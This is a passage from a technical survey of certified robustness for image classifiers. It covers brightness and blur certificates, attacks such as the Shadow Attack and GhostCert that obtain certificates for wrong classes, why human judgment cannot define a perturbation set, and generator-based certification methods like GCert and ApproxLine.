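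How much a photograph can be darkened before people can no longer recognize what it shows depends on the photograph. Li and colleagues certified brightness shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction. A shift of −0.4 leaves the contents of a daylight picture visible. In a night photograph with no pixel above 0.4, the same shift lowers every pixel to zero or below, which a screen would show as solid black. The effect of blur also depends on the photograph. Their strongest certified blur, with a radius of six pixels, softens a truck that fills the frame but reduces a distant stop sign to a smudge.

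The labelling oracle would declare the black rectangle and the smudge unclassifiable. They are not invariance adversarial examples by the definition above, because people don't assign them a new class. The certificate still guarantees the answer "stop sign" for both, though nobody could find a stop sign in either. That is harmless for some uses, but a system that should report unrecognisable images would be better off without the guarantee.

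So each range depends on a judgment that someone makes before the proof begins. Tramèr and colleagues also had to make one to construct their digits. They assumed that rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 6 pixels, shears of up to 20% and resizing by up to 50% do not change a digit's class. They then checked the assumption with human labellers and dropped candidates that violated it.

A person can easily check a rotation by looking at a few dozen copies between −30 and 30 degrees and seeing whether the digit is still recognizable as the same one. An L∞ ball around an MNIST image allows 784 pixels to change independently, so it contains too many images for anyone to check this way. Finding images inside the ball that people would label as a different digit took a purpose-built search and patient work in an image editor.

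### Certificates for the wrong class

The other failure can occur even when every image in the certified set has the same true class. A deployed classifier certifies the ball around whatever picture it receives, even if someone has already altered that picture. An attacker can therefore move an image well outside its original certified ball, to a point where the classifier gives the same wrong class to every image within some radius. The two certified balls cannot overlap if their predicted classes differ, because the classifier would have to give two classes to any image in both. The change must be larger than the two radii combined, so the attacker's difficulty is making it look natural.

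Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built the Shadow Attack to do this. It drops the usual limit on the size of the change and instead penalizes three things that people would notice:

- a large average change in any colour channel;
- abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the change is smooth;
- different changes to red, green and blue, so that areas get lighter or darker but keep their colour.

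The result resembles soft shadows across the picture, which can be large in L2 distance and still easy to overlook.

The attack on randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to 400 copies of the altered picture and adjusts the alteration until the network assigns the copies to a chosen wrong class. A larger majority for that class means a larger certified radius, so the same adjustments also strengthen the certificate. In one ImageNet example, the smoothed classifier labelled a black swan "hook" with a large certified radius.

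When the attack could change each colour channel separately, it succeeded on every test image for which the smoothed classifier returned a prediction. When it had to change all three equally, it succeeded on 98.5%. The table compares the average certified radii of unaltered and attacked images.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Unaltered pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
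| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that attacked pictures get larger radii on average. This holds in their results for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the radii were about equal at the lowest noise level and clearly smaller at the other two. The attack may have been weaker on ImageNet because it tried only 10 of the 999 wrong classes to save computing time.

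Deterministic certificates gave no better protection. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, the method behind the certified MNIST network. For an L∞ limit of 8 brightness steps, nine small networks classified and certified an average of 28% of unaltered pictures correctly. Of the attacked pictures, 33% received a wrong class together with a certificate. (For a limit of 2 steps, the paper's text and table give very different success rates.)

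The paper shows examples of the altered pictures but reports no poll of viewers, so those examples are its only evidence that people would still see the original class. Few readers would mistake the swan for a hook, but this is weaker evidence than the responses of the 40 labellers in the MNIST study.

### Ghost certificates

The Shadow Attack's changes are large, and a careful viewer can sometimes spot them. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, asked whether much smaller changes would work. Their attack, GhostCert, changes only the parts of a picture that most affect the network's output. It maps those parts, uses a segmentation model to divide the picture along the outlines of objects, and confines the change to the segments that best match the map. The edges of the altered area then coincide with edges already in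 the picture.

In one of their examples, the original picture had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack obtained a radius of 1.14 for a wrong class with an L2 change of 13.28, and GhostCert obtained 1.23 with a change of 4. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, a change of 4 alters each value by about 1%, or between two and three brightness steps. A certified radius of 0.5 corresponds to about a third of one step. GhostCert concentrates its change, so the areas it alters change by more than this average. An attacker can therefore make changes that people would overlook but that lie far outside the certified ball.

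For each combination of model and noise level, Vo and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet pictures that the model had already classified correctly and certified. They assumed the attacker had full access to the network. Against a smoothed ensemble of three networks at σ = 0.25, GhostCert caused a wrong answer for nearly all pictures, and the Shadow Attack did so for about 40%. When the attacker had to reach one particular wrong class, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of pictures and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. More noise made the targeted attack considerably harder.

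Vo and colleagues also tested DensePure, a defence that uses an image generator to clean the noisy copies before a classifier votes on them. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on between 30% and 100% of pictures, depending on how large a change it could make. They still rate DensePure as the strongest of the three defences they tried. The false certificates were often as large as those of the original pictures, but for the ensemble at σ = 1 they were smaller.

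A targeted attack that fails to produce the attacker's chosen class can still leave the user without an answer. With σ = 0.5 and a change of only 2, 84% of targeted attempts on a single smoothed network made it abstain.

In a survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, people judged GhostCert's pictures more natural than the Shadow Attack's in 58% to 74% of responses, depending on the size of the change. Because the survey only compared the two attacks, it doesn't establish that people fail to notice the changes or that they would give the altered picture its original class, though with changes this small the class is hardly in doubt.

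A similar problem exists for patch attacks, which cover a small area of the picture, for instance with a sticker. *MRCert* (2026) describes how an attacker can obtain a certificate for a wrong answer this way, and develops a method for certifying pictures that may already carry a patch.

Certificates for rotation have the same weakness. Suppose a classifier mistakes a truck for a frog at every angle between 50 and 70 degrees. Someone who submits the truck turned by 60 degrees will get the answer "frog" with a valid certificate for 10 degrees either way. A rotation certificate also does not rule out that someone altered the picture's shading or colours before submitting it.

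### What a user can conclude from a certificate

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue that researchers describe certificates in a way that is easy to misunderstand. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest picture that the classifier puts in a different class. Papers often present it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. This is right only if the starting picture is unaltered and its predicted class is correct, which a researcher knows from the test label but a user does not know. If the picture a user receives is itself an attack, the nearest picture with a different predicted class may be one that the classifier gets right.

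They illustrate this with a classifier that returns the same class for every picture, with a probability of 0.75. Under smoothing with σ = 0.5, every picture would get a certified radius of about 0.34. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, nine in ten of these certificates would be for the wrong class. The classifier's certified accuracy would be only 10%, which would reveal the problem, but a user who sees one picture and one certificate has no correct label to check the prediction against.

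Cullen and colleagues allow that certificate size could help to rank pictures by risk, since attacked pictures tend to lie near a boundary between classes and so might get smaller certificates, but they point out that no theorem supports this. In the Shadow Attack results, however, the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures had larger certified radii than the unaltered ones at every noise level. Cullen and colleagues conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives reliable, usable information. Even a missing certificate is a weak signal of an attack, because incomplete methods also fail to certify many unaltered pictures.

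Certificates may help an attacker. If a picture has a certified radius of 0.5, no smaller change can succeed, so an attacker who knows the radius can skip those changes and try larger ones. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that attacks using this information found smaller successful changes than earlier attacks had, and recommends keeping certificates and class probabilities confidential. Following that advice would make it harder to use certificates to reassure the public.

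A certificate shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Brau et al. add that certifying correctness would require knowing the true class at the time of prediction, which no current approach comes close to providing. Ghiasi et al. and Vo et al. agree that their attacks leave the certificates mathematically valid.

Stability is also useful when someone may have tampered with the picture. Mangal and colleagues explain that a certificate for the received picture can also cover the original. If an attacker can change a picture by at most 0.5 and the received picture has a certified radius of 0.5, the original lies inside the certified ball and has the same predicted class, so the attacker cannot have changed the prediction. An operator can stop every attack within the limit by rejecting pictures without a certificate or passing them to a person. The Shadow Attack and GhostCert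 succeed because they exceed the limit. Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee for attackers who stay within the limit, so the dispute is mainly about whether real attackers would do so and whether users understand the condition. The attacks are fairly strong evidence for Cullen and colleagues on the first point, since an attacker does not have to keep a change small in L2 distance when a larger one looks just as natural.

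The reply works less well for the MNIST experiment. Researchers present certified accuracy as a lower bound on accuracy under attack, which is a claim about correctness. The certified network had a bound of 87% but scored 12% on the handmade digits. This does not contradict the theorem of Mangal and colleagues, because the theorem assumes that the true class is constant throughout each ball. They call their assumptions mild and argue that this one is feasible when examples of different classes lie far enough apart. That argument fits MNIST poorly, because people changed their label for about a quarter of the handmade digits at a limit of 0.3, even though different digits are far apart in L∞ distance. Two different digits nearly always have some pixel that is almost black in one and almost white in the other.

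## Why human judgment does not yield a perturbation set

Researchers chose the perturbation sets described so far because they could calculate with them, and then checked or assumed that each set kept the class the same. A more direct approach would be to certify a classifier over the label-preserving set, which contains every image that people put in the same class as the original. Several arguments of varying strength suggest that nobody can do this for the whole set, but they do not rule out guarantees about parts of it.

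### From yes-or-no answers to a set

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the standard definition of a specification, the statement that a verifier tries to prove. It says that every input meeting a given input condition produces an output meeting a given output condition. For images, the input condition is usually a lower and an upper limit for each pixel. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual file format for such problems accepts only linear constraints. DeepG can supply bounds of this kind because it has a formula for each pixel's value at each angle. Randomized smoothing doesn't need pixel limits, but it requires knowing how a change to the image shifts the distribution of the random copies.

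A person can look at one picture and say whether it still shows a cat, but that answer doesn't set limits on the pixel values. Such limits would not help anyway, because cats can be black or white and can sit anywhere in the frame, so each pixel can take almost any value in some cat picture. Limits wide enough for all cat pictures would therefore also admit most pictures of frogs and trucks.

Smoothing has a similar problem. Smoothing over "cat pictures" would require a way to turn one cat picture into random others, and a formula for how the results change when the starting picture shows a different cat.

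Training a robust classifier may not require an explicit perturbation set. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) studies learning algorithms that can only consult a "perfect attack oracle", a procedure that takes a classifier and a labelled image and either returns an image in the perturbation set that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that there is none. That confirmation is already a certificate, and people cannot provide it, because recognizing the mistakes they see does not rule out others.

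### One cat picture and all the others

The sets in earlier sections were mostly local. If each picture's set contains its rotations of up to 10 degrees, the original's set includes the picture turned by 8 degrees but not the one turned by 16, even though the picture turned by 16 degrees is in the set of the one turned by 8.

"Same class", by contrast, is an equivalence relation. Every image has the same class as itself, the order of comparison makes no difference, and if x has the same class as x′, and x′ has the same class as x″, then x has the same class as x″. The relation therefore divides all classifiable images into groups that do not overlap, one for each class. The label-preserving set of a photograph of a tabby on a sofa is the whole group of cat pictures.

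Requiring the images to be altered versions of the tabby photograph does not make the set smaller, because changing enough pixels turns any picture into any other. Limiting the change would make the set smaller, but would again require a norm ball or a range of parameters.

Now suppose that, for each class c, a classifier f labels one image x_c correctly and has a certificate for x_c over its entire label-preserving set. Take any classifiable image z, and let c be its true class. Then z belongs to the label-preserving set of x_c, and

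f(z) = f(x_c) = O(x_c) = O(z).

The certificate gives the first equality, the correct prediction for x_c gives the second, and the shared class gives the third. Ten certificates would therefore prove that a CIFAR-10 classifier is right about every classifiable image, including images not yet taken, and 1,000 would prove the same for an ImageNet classifier.

If f mislabels a single cat picture anywhere, no cat picture that it labels correctly can have a certificate over the whole label-preserving set. A classifier with 99% accuracy that makes at least one mistake in every class would therefore have a certified accuracy of zero. With norm balls, by contrast, a method can certify 60% of the test images without certifying the rest. Over the whole label-preserving set, robustness is equivalent to perfect accuracy within a class, whatever the proof method or network size.

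A more modest goal is to certify each image up to the point where its class changes. Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest change that gives x a different class according to the labelling oracle, so a ball around x with a smaller radius contains no image of another class. ε*(x) is hard to find. Drawing a convincing 5 within 0.3 of a 3 shows that ε* for that 3 is at most 0.3, but to show that it is at least 0.2, one must show that no image closer than 0.2 has a different class.

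### What a finite number of answers can settle

There are finitely many 28-by-28 greyscale pictures with 256 brightness levels, but their number has 1,889 digits. If eight billion people each judged one picture per second for a century, they would judge about 25 billion billion pictures, a number with 20 digits. Their answers would be compatible with many different labellings of the rest.

Random checks support a weaker claim. Suppose someone draws 10,000 altered pictures at random, people label them, and the classifier agrees every time. If the classifier fails on a share p of pictures drawn in this way, the chance of 10,000 agreements in a row is

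(1 − p)^10,000.

This chance is 5% when p is about 0.03%, and smaller when p is larger. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a system that handles a million such pictures a day could still make 300 mistakes a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million checks without an error.

The bound applies only to pictures sampled the same way as the ones checked. If the checks used daylight photographs, the bound doesn't limit the failure rate at night. An attacker doesn't choose pictures at random and needs only one failure among all possible pictures.

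Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, show how far the random failure rate and the worst case can differ. They replaced pictures with points in 500 dimensions, so that a formula could give the true class without human labelling. The two classes were spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network they trained made no errors on 20 million random points.

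They then searched for errors by moving each point along its own sphere, which cannot change the true class, in whichever direction made the network do worse. On the inner sphere, the nearest error the search found was 0.18 away on average, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. A typical point had an error close to it, even though errors were so rare that a sample of 20 million random points contained none.

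A simpler network in the same study allowed an exact check. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid described by 500 numbers, and the network classified every point correctly if and only if each number was between about 0.59 and 1. A version trained on a million points also made no errors on 20 million random points, but 325 of its 500 numbers were outside the range. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, far too low for random checks to detect. A version that received new training points at every step had all 500 numbers in the range, which proves that it classifies every point correctly. The proof was possible because a point's class depends only on its distance from the centre, and nobody has a comparable formula for whether an image shows a cat.

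Finite samples can support a claim about infinitely many images if something connects the sampled images to the rest. DeepG uses a limit on how fast a pixel's value can change with the rotation angle. Randomized smoothing uses a theorem that limits how much the classifier's vote over noisy copies can change as the image changes. Human labels would need a proven threshold below which no change to the image alters any viewer's answer, and nobody knows how to derive one for photographs.

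### A distance that always ranks the same class closer

A better measure of distance might seem to solve the problem. If all cats were close to one another and far from all dogs, a ball of the right size would match human judgment. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle if, for every image x, every image x₁ of the same class and every image x₂ of a different class,

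dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

The L2 distance isn't aligned with human judgment. Random noise can be as large in L2 distance as the change from goldfinch to pineapple described earlier, yet it is hardly visible and the picture still shows a goldfinch.

They prove a lemma that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier, by showing how to turn each into the other.

Suppose first that someone has an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class. If a new picture shows a cat, the example cat is the only example of the same class, so by the definition of an aligned distance it must be the nearest. Giving each picture the class of its nearest example therefore classifies every classifiable picture correctly. For MNIST, ten labelled digits would be enough.

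Suppose someone has a perfect classifier f and defines the distance between two images as 0 if f gives both the same class and 1 otherwise. Two images of cats are then at distance 0, and an image of a cat and an image of a dog are at distance 1, so the distance is aligned.

The second half also shows that an aligned distance may not help a verifier much. Under this distance, the ball of radius one half around a cat picture is the set of all cat pictures, but the verifier still has no description of that set to start from.

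The lemma shows that finding an aligned distance cannot be an easy preliminary step, because anyone who had one would already have solved the classification problem. It does not rule out that such a distance exists. The lemma concerns only exact alignment, so a distance that ranks most pairs correctly could be much easier to build. A proof that used an approximate distance like this would depend on knowing which pairs it ranks incorrectly.

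### Useful parts and disputed pictures

For a certificate, S(x) only has to lie inside the label-preserving set, not cover it, and people can see that a truck turned by 10 degrees is still a truck without a perfect classifier. The arguments above don't count against certificates of this kind, but they do rule out an easy way to get from many such certificates to the full set, since there is no way to tell how much of the set the certified parts cover. Mangal and colleagues defend norm balls on similar grounds, as a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters.

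The labelling oracle is also an idealization, because people disagree about some pictures. Suppose two pictures count as the same class when at least 70% of viewers class them together. Of ten viewers, seven might class picture A with B, and seven might class B with C, but only four might class A with C. "Same class" is then not an equivalence relation, and the derivation fails for these pictures.

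The argument still holds for pictures on which everyone agrees. Any two pictures that everyone says show a cat pass the 70% test, so a certificate covering everything that matches one of them would prove that the classifier labels all the others correctly. In the MNIST study described earlier, everyone agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so disagreement removes only a small part of the problem.

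### A slow but reliable labeller

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, observes that it is extremely hard to write down when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat, and that if we could, we would probably not need a neural network. Engineers would still want one if the correct program took an hour per picture or needed a data centre, while the classifier had to run in a car. They could then use the slow program as the specification for the fast network.

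Verification tools can already express such a comparison. Alberti and colleagues give an example in which the outputs of two networks must differ by at most 0.125 for every valid input. Their example has five input numbers, while a picture has thousands, so a proof for pictures would be much harder. For a classifier, the claim would be that the fast network answers "cat" wherever the reference network does. The claim is completely formal and avoids circularity because the reference is not the classifier under test.

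The value of a proof that a network agrees with a reference depends on the reference. If the reference is another trained network, the proof shows only that the two agree, and both may be wrong about the same image. A panel of people would be a better reference, but nobody can write a panel into a proof, so its answers cover only a finite sample of images.

### Scenes with known contents

Labels can also come from the scene instead of from a viewer. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) start with a set of world states and a camera model that turns each state into an image. Because they know the right answer for each state, they can prove that a network's answer is correct, not only that it is stable.

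The Tiler method divides the possible states into small cells. For each cell, it computes the range of correct answers and the range of values each pixel can take. A verifier uses the pixel ranges to bound the network's output, and comparing these bounds with the range of correct answers gives a limit on the error. For a classifier, a cell passes if all its states have the same true class and the verifier proves that the network gives that class throughout the cell.

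Yang and Rinard tested a network that estimates a camera's position on a simple simulated road. The camera could move across a range of about 4 metres and turn by up to 60 degrees either way. They divided these positions and angles into 960,000 cells, and checking them took about 15 hours on 40 processors. They proved that the network's estimate of the angle is never wrong by more than 7.13 degrees. The largest error they found by sampling was 4.08 degrees, so the bound is fairly tight.

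This is an exception to the claim that only a perfect classifier could supply the labels. It works because two numbers describe every state and the camera model is exact. Adding a third number with 1,000 steps, such as the camera's height, would raise the number of cells to 960 million and, at the same speed, increase the computing time to more than a year and a half.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) handles more realistic scenes, made of up to 750,000 soft coloured blobs that software can fit to ordinary photographs. It computes a lower and an upper limit for the colour of each pixel over a continuous range of camera positions and angles, or over changes to the scene itself. A verifier could start from these limits. Each calculation still covers only one scene and a stated range of changes.

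To cover "every picture of a cat", someone would have to supply models of all cats in all surroundings, and a person would have to decide which models count as cats. The scene's label can also differ from a viewer's, since a simulated cat behind a sofa is still labelled "cat" though nobody looking at the picture would give that answer. The user also may not know whether the guarantee applies to a real photograph. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to tell whether a picture could have come from even their simple road.

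### Can anyone specify semantic similarity?

Mangal and colleagues make the broadest claim. They write in a heading that general semantic similarity "cannot be formally specified and certified", but qualify this with "arguably" in the text below it. They offer no proof, but argue that the obvious alternative, a second network that judges similarity, does not specify anything, because similarity is then whatever that network computes. They add that an attacker might fool both networks, and *LipSim* (2023) reports successful attacks on a leading similarity network.

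Taken literally, the claim is too strong. A network with fixed weights is a mathematical function, so "the reference network gives both pictures the same class" is a formal specification. However, there is no proof that this function agrees with people on every picture, and such a proof would need a formal description of people's judgments, which the network was supposed to provide. The weaker claim, that no formal specification has been proved to match human judgment, is well supported, and the equivalence argument and the lemma show why a complete specification would be so hard to obtain.

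Recent work on verification mostly accepts this limit and instead proves results about small changes around known inputs. Alberti and colleagues explain this focus by saying that, for images and text, specifying what a network should compute is "often impractical—if not impossible". Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) add in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the set of inputs a network will receive in use usually has no precise mathematical definition, so researchers approximate it with small regions around the training examples.

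Cordeiro and colleagues describe an older benchmark, a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Its inputs are five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft and that aircraft's relative direction. Each measurement has a physical meaning, so engineers could write requirements directly, for example that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A single pixel has no such meaning, so engineers cannot describe a pedestrian with a short list of limits on pixel values.

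Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*. They wanted guarantees for a network that finds the middle of the road for a small robot car on a Lego track, and they had 385 pictures. Because they could not describe all possible pictures of the track, they could only try to verify small regions around the ones they had. They conclude that this gives no real guarantee for new pictures.

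Some researchers write requirements about the physical situation instead. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts", which assign to each physical state a set of outputs that includes the vision network's actual outputs in at least some of the relevant environments. Engineers can then reason about the rest of the system without defining what a picture of that state looks like. The contract requires a measurable state, such as a vehicle's position, so it suits control systems better than a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs.

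*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) lets an engineer specify a situation with a reference picture. To require that a robot always avoid anything resembling fire, the engineer supplies a photograph of a fire, which a pretrained network converts into a list of numbers. A monitor compares these numbers with those for the current camera picture. The engineer does not have to define fire in pixels, but the network determines what resembles it, and the monitor checks pictures only as they arrive.

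## Transformations learned by generative models

A trained network can also supply the perturbation set. A generative model, or generator, turns a short list of numbers into an image. The list is a point in the generator's latent space, and moving the point changes the image. If the generator learned from photographs of faces, some movements change the hairstyle or close the eyes, although nobody has a formula for either change. Connecting the generator's output to a classifier makes one longer network. A verifier can then try to prove that

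f(G(z)) = f(x) for every z in Z,

where G is the generator and Z is a region of the latent space. The perturbation set contains the images G(z). The small network that imitated lens blur in veriFIRE worked the same way, but its four inputs were physical quantities. A latent coordinate has no meaning until someone looks at the pictures it produces.

### Changes as directions

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, present GCert, which handles rotation, weather, artistic style, hair colour and posture in much the same way. It starts from the latent point z that reproduces a photograph and assigns a direction s to each kind of change. The image

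x′ = G(z + δ·s)

shows the change by an amount δ. As δ grows from zero to its limit, the latent point moves along a straight segment.

A certificate is about hair colour only if the segment changes hair colour and nothing else. Yuan and colleagues call this requirement independence. In an ordinary generator, moving one latent coordinate can both turn a dog around and make it stand up. GCert therefore computes how each pixel changes with a small step in each latent coordinate, removes the part it treats as noise, and splits the rest into perpendicular directions. This gave about 35 directions for a generator of 256-by-256 celebrity photographs, but only two to four for a CIFAR-10 generator. To change the eyes alone, GCert takes a direction that affects the eye region and keeps only the part that leaves the other pixels unchanged.

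This calculation describes small steps from z, while a certificate may cover a long segment. Perpendicular directions also do not necessarily match properties that people have names for. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic test can determine whether a particular change of this kind is present or how far it has gone. A person has to look at the images to judge, for example, whether a direction closes the eyes.

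The other requirement is continuity: the picture must change gradually along the segment. In ordinary generators, two neighbouring points sometimes give very different pictures. GCert retrains the generator with an extra penalty that pulls the picture from a point between two latent points towards the corresponding mixture of their pictures. GCert also keeps the original training goal of realistic pictures, but the penalty partly works against it, because mixing two pictures of a digit at different angles gives a double exposure. In the published examples, the digits do turn gradually.

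Yuan and colleagues argue that with both properties the segment contains every intermediate image and no others. Their argument relies on a distance between the meanings of two images, which they call implicit and give no formula for. Limiting how fast an image changes also does not prevent unintended changes, since a digit could grow thicker and then thinner again while it turns. To test their claim, they measured the smallest rectangle around the digit in images from randomly chosen points on the segments. In all 10,000 checks, the rectangle's angle, position or size stayed within the intended range. But this test leaves the points between samples unchecked, just as a grid of angles does, and there is no equivalent test for closed eyes or fog.

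### Why a segment is cheap to check

A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its neurons crosses zero. A complete verifier may have to consider every combination of neurons above and below zero. A layer of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰.

Along a segment, the sum in each first-layer neuron changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. The 100 neurons therefore cut the segment into at most 101 pieces. Each piece is still straight when it leaves the layer, so the next layer can cut it into at most 101 more, giving at most 10,201 pieces after two layers. After the last layer, every class score is linear along each piece. If the correct class has the highest score at both ends of a piece, it also has the highest score everywhere in between, so comparing scores at the ends is an exact check.

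GCert uses an existing tool, ExactLine, for this step. For a classifier with L layers of N neurons, Yuan and colleagues estimate that the computation required falls from (2^N)^L to (N²)^L. N is squared because adding the generator roughly doubles the number of layers. The computation is polynomial in N only when the number of layers is fixed, and it still grows exponentially with depth.

Most of this saving comes from having a single parameter. Rotation also has only one, but DeepG has to enclose each pixel's curve between straight lines. GCert's generator replaces the curve with a chain of straight pieces that a verifier can analyze exactly. Generators usually end in a smooth S-shaped function, which GCert replaces with ReLU functions to keep every piece straight. The method is therefore complete for the generator's imitation of rotation, but this does not show that the imitation matches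 real rotation.

The same caution applies to comparing pixel bounds. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST, the average gap between a pixel's lower and upper bounds was 0.075 with GCert and 0.120 with DeepG. Yuan and colleagues present this as a gain in precision. But DeepG's bounds contain every true rotation of the digit, while GCert's contain every image on the generator's segment, so GCert's bounds could also be narrower if the generator left out some rotations.

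### Complete proofs for digits, weaker guarantees for faces and fog

Yuan and colleagues ran complete verification on four MNIST networks, using 100 test digits for each. The table gives the average range over which a network's prediction provably stayed the same.

| Network | Rotation | Shift | Scaling | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 41.1° | 6.5 pixels | 32% | 0.98 |
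| 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 52.9° | 7.6 pixels | 39% | 1.76 |
| 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 72.3° | 9.1 pixels | 44% | 3.86 |
| Same, trained on altered copies | 90.0° | 9.3 pixels | 51% | 3.85 |

If verification fails at some angle, the generator can produce an image at that angle that the network misclassifies. With an incomplete method, a failure would not guarantee this. A 90-degree range may be too wide, because rotating a 6 by 90 degrees takes it halfway to a 9.

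These complete proofs cover only rotation, shift and scaling, which already have formulas. Yuan and colleagues chose them because a range measured in degrees or pixels has a clear meaning. They report weaker guarantees for the changes that motivated the method.

Yuan and colleagues tested a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. For 100 pairs, they altered one of the two 64-by-64-pixel pictures and computed bounds on the share of altered pictures for which the network's answer stayed the same. That share was between 97.6% and 100% for turning the head, between 95.0% and 98.1% for hair colour, and between 90.3% and 95.2% for nose size. It was only between 60.3% and 69.7% for changes to the eyes, which included adding glasses. In a similar test of a larger network, a ResNet, changes of artistic style and weather changed the network's answers much more easily than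 geometric changes did.

For weather, GCert uses a separate generator for each effect, with an extra input that sets the effect's strength. Each generator learns from two collections of pictures, such as sunny and rainy road scenes, which need not show the same places. A second network learns the reverse change, and the two are trained so that a picture passed through both comes back unchanged. Yuan and colleagues applied rain and fog to 500 pictures of 256 by 128 pixels and checked whether a network's steering decision stayed the same. They used an incomplete verifier that could handle pictures of this size.

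| Strength | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 80.3% | 75.2% |
| 0.8 | 70.9% | 61.7% |

The table shows the share of pictures certified, and the rest are "unknown". Yuan and colleagues left out rotation and similar changes here because they would alter the correct steering angle.

### Images the generator leaves out or distorts

A proof about the joined network covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator was trained only on pictures of drizzle, the certificate does not cover a downpour that hides the lane markings, even if it covers the generator's rain at full strength. The generator may also produce pictures that do not belong in the set. For example, the direction for hair colour may also change the shape of the face until the picture shows someone else. A proof that the network still outputs "same person" then guarantees a wrong answer.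 For rotation, anyone can look for both problems by comparing the generated pictures with the formula, but there is no such formula for fog.

Yuan and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier method that certifies the path between two given pictures. They point out that the path from a picture to a copy rotated by 30 degrees may include a copy rotated by 90 degrees, and that the path between two views of a face may also change the person's gender. GCert relies on independence and continuity to prevent this, but the evidence for both is limited to small calculations and sampled checks.

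On missing images, they reply that no verification tool covers unseen changes, and that users will not mistake a certificate for one kind of change for protection against another. A user who is worried about a particular gap can add pictures to the generator's training data, and a few dozen are usually enough for a new kind of change. This helps only with gaps the user knows about, and users cannot tell from a certificate for "fog" which kinds of fog the training pictures contained.

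An experiment with artificial pictures of rectangles supports the objection. The generator reproduced only the kinds of change present in its training pictures, and only up to the largest amount found there. It filled in amounts between the examples, so the training pictures did not need to include every angle.

Training a generator on natural photographs makes distortions such as an eye turning into a nose less likely. Yuan and colleagues say it rules them out, but they offer no theorem to show this, and they use a continuity penalty because ordinary generators do distort pictures. Inspection is practical because there is only one parameter to vary. A person can look through a few dozen pictures along a segment and reject it if the face turns into someone else's. But GCert computes the direction separately for each photograph, so each segment needs its own inspection, whereas the limits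 for rotation can be set once for a whole dataset.

### The share of images that pass

Before GCert, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev followed a segment through a generator and a classifier in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020), using a tool called ApproxLine on photographs of celebrities. They encoded a photograph and its mirror image as two latent points. If the head is turned slightly to one side, the points between them generate pictures of it at intermediate angles. A single set of linear bounds for the whole turn would also have to include superimposed images of the two end pictures.

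The generator had 74,128 neurons, and the network that recognized attributes such as "bald" or "young" had another 24,676. Exact tracking often ran out of memory because a good generator bends the segment into very many pieces. ApproxLine keeps the long pieces exact and replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with boxes of interval bounds, which are looser but still sound.

ApproxLine also records what share of the original segment each piece or box represents. Suppose pieces representing 70% of the segment are classified correctly, a box representing 20% lies entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary, and a box representing the last 10% straddles it. Then between 90% and 100% of the images are classified correctly. These bounds are deterministic guarantees, unlike the statistical estimates in randomized smoothing. Over 100 pairs of photographs, the average gap between the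 two bounds was less than 0.2 percentage points, and the calculation took less than 30 seconds. Random sampling often failed to reach that precision within a minute.

For one photograph, Mirman and colleagues proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes kept their value throughout the turn of the head. When the change was an added moustache, 30 of the 40 stayed constant. The attribute "no beard" did not, and the bounds put the share of images that kept it between 83.522% and 83.528%. People could disagree about whether it should have stayed constant, since some would count a moustache as the beginning of a beard. The percentage is a share of the latent segment, so it does not predict how often the network would be right about people with moustaches. A different generator could change the percentage by spreading the same pictures differently along the segment.

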